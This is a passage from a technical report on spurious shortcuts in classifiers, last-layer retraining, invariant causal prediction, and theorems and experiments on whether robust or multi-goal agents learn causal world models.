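
But the repair failed for cars and trucks when the digit was a perfectly reliable shortcut in training, because the core feature, the vehicle, was much harder to learn. When the digit didn't match the vehicle in 1% or 5% of the training pictures, a network with a new last layer could identify the vehicle almost as accurately as one trained without the digit. This fits the XOR analysis, in which the core feature barely develops if such exceptions are extremely rare, but some units learn it if there are enough of them, while others keep the shortcut. A new last layer only changes how much weight each unit gets, so it can't recover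 a feature that no unit has learned.

The repair also depends on the data used for retraining. Earlier work had reported gains even when these data had the same imbalance as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that neural collapse explained these gains, but found little sign of it in networks trained for the usual length of time. They then varied the balance of both datasets and found that retraining tended to help only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. Some methods improve the balance without anyone labelling the shortcut, for example by giving more weight to examples that the original network gets wrong. However, reweighting can't balance data that contain no exceptions to the shortcut.

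Success on standard benchmarks may not carry over to medicine. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can improve accuracy for the worst group while the network remains susceptible to the shortcut.

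## Staying accurate when conditions change: what this forces a model to learn

A model that stays accurate through many different changes in conditions can't be relying on a shortcut that any of those changes would break. Data from a single distribution don't determine the mechanism that produced them, as the pooled peas showed. Accuracy under enough different conditions can reveal that mechanism, but the theorems that establish this require strong assumptions.

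### A cause keeps its coefficient

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the fact that if a model's inputs are exactly the target's direct causes, their relation to the target stays the same when someone intervenes on anything except the target. A model that leaves out a cause or includes an effect has no such guarantee.

Suppose the yield $Y$ of a field depends on the water $W$ it gets, and the farmer's revenue $R$ depends on the yield. In suitable units, measured from their averages,

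$$Y = W + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad R = Y + \varepsilon_R$$

where the noise terms are independent and $\varepsilon_Y$ has variance 1. In environment A, $W$ and $\varepsilon_R$ also have variance 1. In environment B, an irrigation trial raises the variance of $W$ to 4, and an unstable market raises the variance of $\varepsilon_R$ to 4. The table shows the best linear models of the yield in each environment.

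| Inputs | Coefficients in A | Squared error in A | Coefficients in B | Squared error in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Revenue | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 2.22 |
| Water and revenue | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 |

Only the model that uses just the cause has the same coefficient and error in A and B, but it is the least accurate of the three in A. Someone who chose by accuracy in A would pick the model with both inputs, and its error would rise from 0.5 to 1.25 if they used it unchanged in B.

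Peters and colleagues look for causes by testing, for every possible set of inputs, whether the coefficients and the distribution of the errors are the same in all environments. They count an input as a cause only if it belongs to every set that passes. This step protects against sets that pass for the wrong reason. If the irrigation trial had been the only change, the model with both inputs would have kept its coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 and passed. The water-only model would also have passed, and water is the only input the two models share, so the method would still have identified only water as a cause.

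With tests at the 5% level, the probability of selecting any input that is not a cause is at most 5%. The method may select too few causes, and with a single environment it selects none, because the empty set of inputs always passes the test. Adding environments can only increase the number of causes that can be identified from the data, and researchers don't need to know what changed between environments. In one set of yeast data, a gene's activity varied more after researchers knocked out other genes, but its relation to a second gene's activity showed no significant change. The second gene is therefore a candidate cause of the first gene's activity.

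The guarantee requires some set of inputs to have the same linear relation to the target, with the same noise, in every environment. A new seed variety in environment B would break this condition by changing the yield directly. Unrecorded sunshine could also break it if dry years are usually sunny and irrigation weakens that link. The search also takes much more computation as inputs are added, since 20 inputs have more than a million subsets.

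### Low regret under every shift

Invariant prediction is a method for researchers, and it doesn't say what a model will learn by itself. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved a theorem about this for agents, meaning systems that choose decisions to make some utility as high as possible. A classifier counts as an agent whose decision is the label and whose utility is minus the loss. A policy is a rule that turns what the agent observes into a decision. The regret of a policy $\pi$ is the utility it loses on average compared with the best policy $\pi^*$:

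$$\delta = E^{\pi^*}[U] - E^{\pi}[U]$$

According to the theorem, an agent whose regret stays low under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. It makes three main assumptions:

- The decision doesn't change anything in the environment that affects the utility. This covers classification and regression but leaves out most games and robot control.
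- The best policy depends on how the environment's variables are distributed. If one policy were best everywhere, an agent could be robust without knowing anything.
- Regret stays low after every local intervention on the environment's variables, including those the agent can't observe, and after every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, for example by fixing its value, adding a constant or swapping yes and no.

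The theorem allows the agent to be told which shift has occurred. Being told makes the task easier, so the theorem also covers agents that have to work out the shift themselves. It does not hold in a few finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the utility but never its average.

If regret is zero, the agent's choices determine the full causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the utility. If regret is small but not zero, the possible error in those probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be impossible to recover. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to choose well under such shifts. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) uses a causal model to plan under shifts, which it represents as interventions on the model.

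### Reading the causal model off an agent's choices

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the model, which the barometer from the start of the report can illustrate. Storms follow on 75% of days when the mercury falls by itself, but on only 19% of days when someone pushes it down at random. Suppose a captain gains 1 by sailing in calm weather, loses 1 by sailing in a storm, and gets 0 by staying in harbour. The captain does best by sailing whenever the chance of a storm is below 50%. The following steps show what the captain's choices imply about pushing the mercury.

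1. Hide the barometer and tell the captain that someone has pushed the mercury down. A captain with zero regret sails.
2. Find an intervention that reverses this choice. Making a storm certain will do.
3. Mix the two, so that someone pushes the mercury down with probability $q$ and otherwise makes a storm certain. If $p$ is the chance of a storm after a push, the overall chance is $pq + (1 - q)$.
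4. Vary $q$ to find where the captain switches between sailing and staying. This happens at $q = 0.617$.
5. The chance of a storm must be 50% at the switch, so $p = 1 - 0.5/q = 0.19$.

Pushing the mercury up gives the same switching point, so the mercury has no effect on storms. Fixing the air pressure gives 75% at low pressure and 5% at normal pressure, so the pressure does affect them. The full proof tests each variable this way while holding the others fixed. It starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works back to their causes, which requires knowing the agent's utility function.

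A captain who knew only the true probability of a storm at each mercury level would put the chance of a storm at 75% after the push and stay in harbour. Sailing would have earned 0.62 on average, so this captain's regret is 0.62.

To some extent, the theorem assumes what it proves, since an agent that chooses well after every intervention has already answered many causal questions. But the agent outputs only decisions, and it is not obvious that these are enough to recover how unobserved variables affect one another.

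The theorem also doesn't show that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data do not identify the causal structure, no learning method can guarantee low regret under all these shifts. A larger network would not solve this problem for someone who has data only on mercury and storms.

### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar theorem about new goals in an unchanging environment. In this theorem, the agent's actions do affect the environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see the current state and can reach any state from any other. Each action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed transition probability $P_{ss'}(a)$.

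A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The depth $n$ of a goal is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence. An agent has failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal up to this depth, its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible. Its policy then determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

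$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The table shows what this guarantees in some typical cases.

| Goal depth | Failure rate | True probability | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10% | 50% | 24 percentage points |
| 101 | 10% | 50% | 7.5 points |
| 1,001 | 10% | 50% | 2.4 points |
| 1,001 | 90% | 50% | 7.1 points |
| 101 | 10% | 1% | 1.5 points |

An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must still have learned a lot about its environment if its goals are deep enough. But for rare events, the possible error can be larger than the probability itself, so the agent in the last row may not have learned that the event can happen at all.

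The extraction again relies on finding the point where the agent's choice switches. Suppose an action leads to a certain state 30% of the time. With its first move, the agent must commit to one of two outcomes, either that the action leads to that state more than $k$ times in 100 attempts or that it does so at most $k$ times. As $k$ increases, the better choice changes from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$" at $k = 30$, which reveals the probability. An agent with a failure rate of 20% might switch at 29 or 31 instead, because the two outcomes are almost equally likely there.

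When an agent has to reach each goal in a single step, its choices show which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. If one action reaches the desired state with probability 60% and another with 30%, the agent picks the first, as it would if the probabilities were 6% and 3%. Richens and colleagues proved that the policy of an optimal agent with only such goals places no useful limit on any transition probability.

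Predicting one step ahead can still teach a model about transitions. A model trained with cross-entropy to predict the next state has to output the transition probabilities themselves, whereas an agent only has to pick the best action.

In the experiments, which used an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the recovered probabilities would be accurate. They were still accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

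*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to some, but not all, environments that the agent can't fully observe. If every state looks the same to the agent, for example, the best policy for the original goals may not depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from the policy.

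An agent needs less causal knowledge to cope with new goals than with new conditions. If two variables change at the same moment, it usually can't tell from the transition probabilities whether one causes the other. It can plan for any goal without knowing this, but if someone might set one of the variables from outside, it does need to know.

### What an agent's values reveal

Many agents estimate the value of each action, meaning the total reward to expect after taking it, with later rewards counting for less. These estimates contain more information than the choices alone. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, used them to recover transition probabilities. If $Q_g(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$ for goal $g$, then

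$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P_{ss'}(a)\,\big[r_g(s') + \gamma V_g(s')\big]$$

where $r_g$ is the reward, $V_g(s')$ is the value of being in state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the weight on later rewards. Reinforcement learning normally uses experience of the environment to find the values. Letcher and colleagues took the values as given and solved for the transition probabilities.

Each goal supplies one equation. If actions have random results, there are as many unknown probabilities as states, so in general the agent needs about as many goals as states. If each action always leads to the same next state, one goal can be enough, provided that no two states have the same number in the brackets. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, two squares at the same distance from the exit have the same number, so you can't tell from the values which of them an action leads to. Adding a small random reward to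 each square removes such ties.

The method worked well even with fewer goals than the theory requires. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. The value estimates were rough, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the error of the dynamics recovered from them was only 0.00012. This is possible because the method relies on how consistent the values of successive states are with each other, and they can be consistent even when all of them are somewhat wrong. By planning with the recovered dynamics, the researchers could make the arm reach a target velocity almost optimally, although the agents had trained only on positions.

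Agents that earned more reward also had more accurate dynamics, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and error. But the agents also differed in network size. A larger network may improve reward and dynamics separately, so the correlation doesn't show that an agent needs accurate dynamics to earn a high reward.

### High reward with inaccurate dynamics

Some agents contain an explicit world model, so their predictions can be checked directly. An encoder turns observations into a list of numbers $z$, and a dynamics model predicts the next $z$ from the current one and the action. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, who showed that a perfect probe can coexist with a faulty rule for how the state changes, call such a world model faithful if it meets two conditions. Predicting forward from an encoded state must give the same result as letting the environment change and encoding the state it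 reaches. Different states of the environment must also have different encodings.

They measure the first condition by latent rollout consistency (LRC). Starting from the first observation of an episode, the dynamics model repeatedly predicts the next $z$, using its own previous output and the actions that were actually taken. After $H$ steps, the researchers compare its prediction $\hat{z}_H$ with the encoding $z_H$ of the real observations:

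$$\text{LRC}(H) = R^2(z_H, \hat{z}_H)$$

The environment in these experiments has no randomness, so a faithful model scores 100% at every $H$. In a noisy environment, even a perfect model would score less. Wang, Cai and Hong (2026), in *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*, simulated a process in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise of variance 1. A model with almost exactly the right coefficient had a squared error of 1.0 one step ahead and 5.1 sixteen steps ahead. The variance of the process is about 5.3, so a perfect model's R-squared sixteen steps ahead is about 3%.

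Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three types of agent on simple control tasks, such as swinging up a pole attached to a cart. TD-MPC2, which learns its world model together with a policy and value estimates, had an LRC of 97.4% after 10 steps on the pole task when it received the exact state. When it received images, its LRC was 29.6%, but the agent still earned a high reward.

LeWM, which learns only to predict and then plans with its predictions, had the opposite problem. With images as input, its LRC after 10 steps was 96.7%, but its reward was 151, compared with 757 when given the exact state. Good short forecasts weren't enough because swinging up the pole takes longer than the 30 steps over which the researchers measured its predictions.

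A broader test used a single TD-MPC2 model that its developers had trained on 30 tasks with 11 simulated bodies. Across the tasks, the rank correlation between reward and LRC after 30 steps was −0.11 ($p = 0.56$). In most tasks with a walking body, the model earned nearly the maximum reward even though its LRC was close to zero.

With 30 tasks, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.45 to 0.26, so a strong positive relation is unlikely. But the correlation compares different tasks, and bodies with more moving parts tend to be harder to predict, so it doesn't show whether a more accurate world model would earn more reward on the same task. The tasks with near-maximal reward and an LRC near zero are stronger evidence that an agent can perform well without an accurate explicit model.

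Training a language model to predict can also improve its actions for reasons unrelated to the predictions. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. One version earned rewards when its prediction resembled the next observation, another when its prediction resembled an observation from an unrelated moment, and a third earned rewards at random.

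| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks completed in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% |
| True next observation | 57.0% | 37.3% |
| Unrelated observation | 27.3% | 34.6% |
| Random reward | 52.8% | 30.4% |

The version trained on unrelated observations predicted much worse than the untrained model but completed three times as many tasks. This was partly because all three trained versions produced far fewer actions that the game could not carry out. Someone who compared only the first two rows would probably have attributed the whole gain to better prediction.

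### Whether this contradicts the theorems

These results don't contradict the theorems, mainly because the agents had too few goals. An agent can be good at one task without having learned how its environment responds in general. Even the model trained on 30 tasks had fewer than three per body on average, and its tasks didn't require long sequences of arbitrary sub-goals. The theorem on goals also assumes a finite number of states, whereas the positions and velocities of these bodies vary continuously. The language model completed little more than a third of its tasks in one attempt, so its regret was far from low even on that narrow range.

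The theorems also show only that the policy as a whole contains the information, not where in the agent that information is. LRC tests only the component that the designers built to predict. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that information about the dynamics may instead be in the networks that compute the policy and the values.

They tested how much these other parts matter by removing them from TD-MPC2 and planning with its dynamics model alone. On the two swing-up tasks, the agents that received exact states still scored about 900 out of 1,000. Those that received images fell to about 550 with a simple pendulum and 400 with the cart. The complete agent plans only three steps ahead and relies on its value estimates beyond that, so errors in a 30-step forecast may hardly affect it.

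This experiment shows that the values and the policy make up for poor dynamics, but it doesn't show that they contain better dynamics. They might encode only which situations are good for the one task. Applying Letcher and colleagues' method to TD-MPC2's value estimates could help show which is true, although many different dynamics might fit the values for a single goal.

A high reward therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent's explicit world model is accurate. Even if that model is inaccurate, the agent may have learned other things about its environment.

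### How many shifts are enough

In practice, nobody can test an agent under all the shifts that Richens and Everitt's theorem requires. Suppose an environment has ten variables, each either on or off. A local intervention can leave a variable alone, switch it on, switch it off or reverse it, which gives $4^{10}$, or about a million, combinations before any mixing. The proof uses only some of these, but it may still require finding the probability of each variable for all 512 settings of the other nine, which means up to 5,120 switching points like the captain's.

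The conditions of the theorem on goals are also hard to meet. According to Letcher and colleagues, the theorem requires competence on a number of goals equal to the depth times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For the small environment with 20 states and 5 actions, that is 100,000 goals at a depth of 50.

By comparison, the pneumonia classifiers were tested on data from three hospital systems. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that is robust to a smaller set of shifts must still learn a causal model, though a less complete one. How much it has to learn depends on what the shifts change. If only the irrigation differed between the two farming environments, the model with both inputs would have the same low error in each. Its user might conclude that it was robust, but its error would rise as soon as the market became unstable. Likewise, a shortcut such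 as the chest drain can work in many hospitals, so the number of test sites is a poor measure of how strict a test is.

The theorem's long list of shifts leaves out some important changes, including new selection biases, which Richens and Everitt don't count as interventions on the environment. If a hospital started to X-ray only patients with severe symptoms, the relation between images and disease in its records could change even though the disease worked as before.
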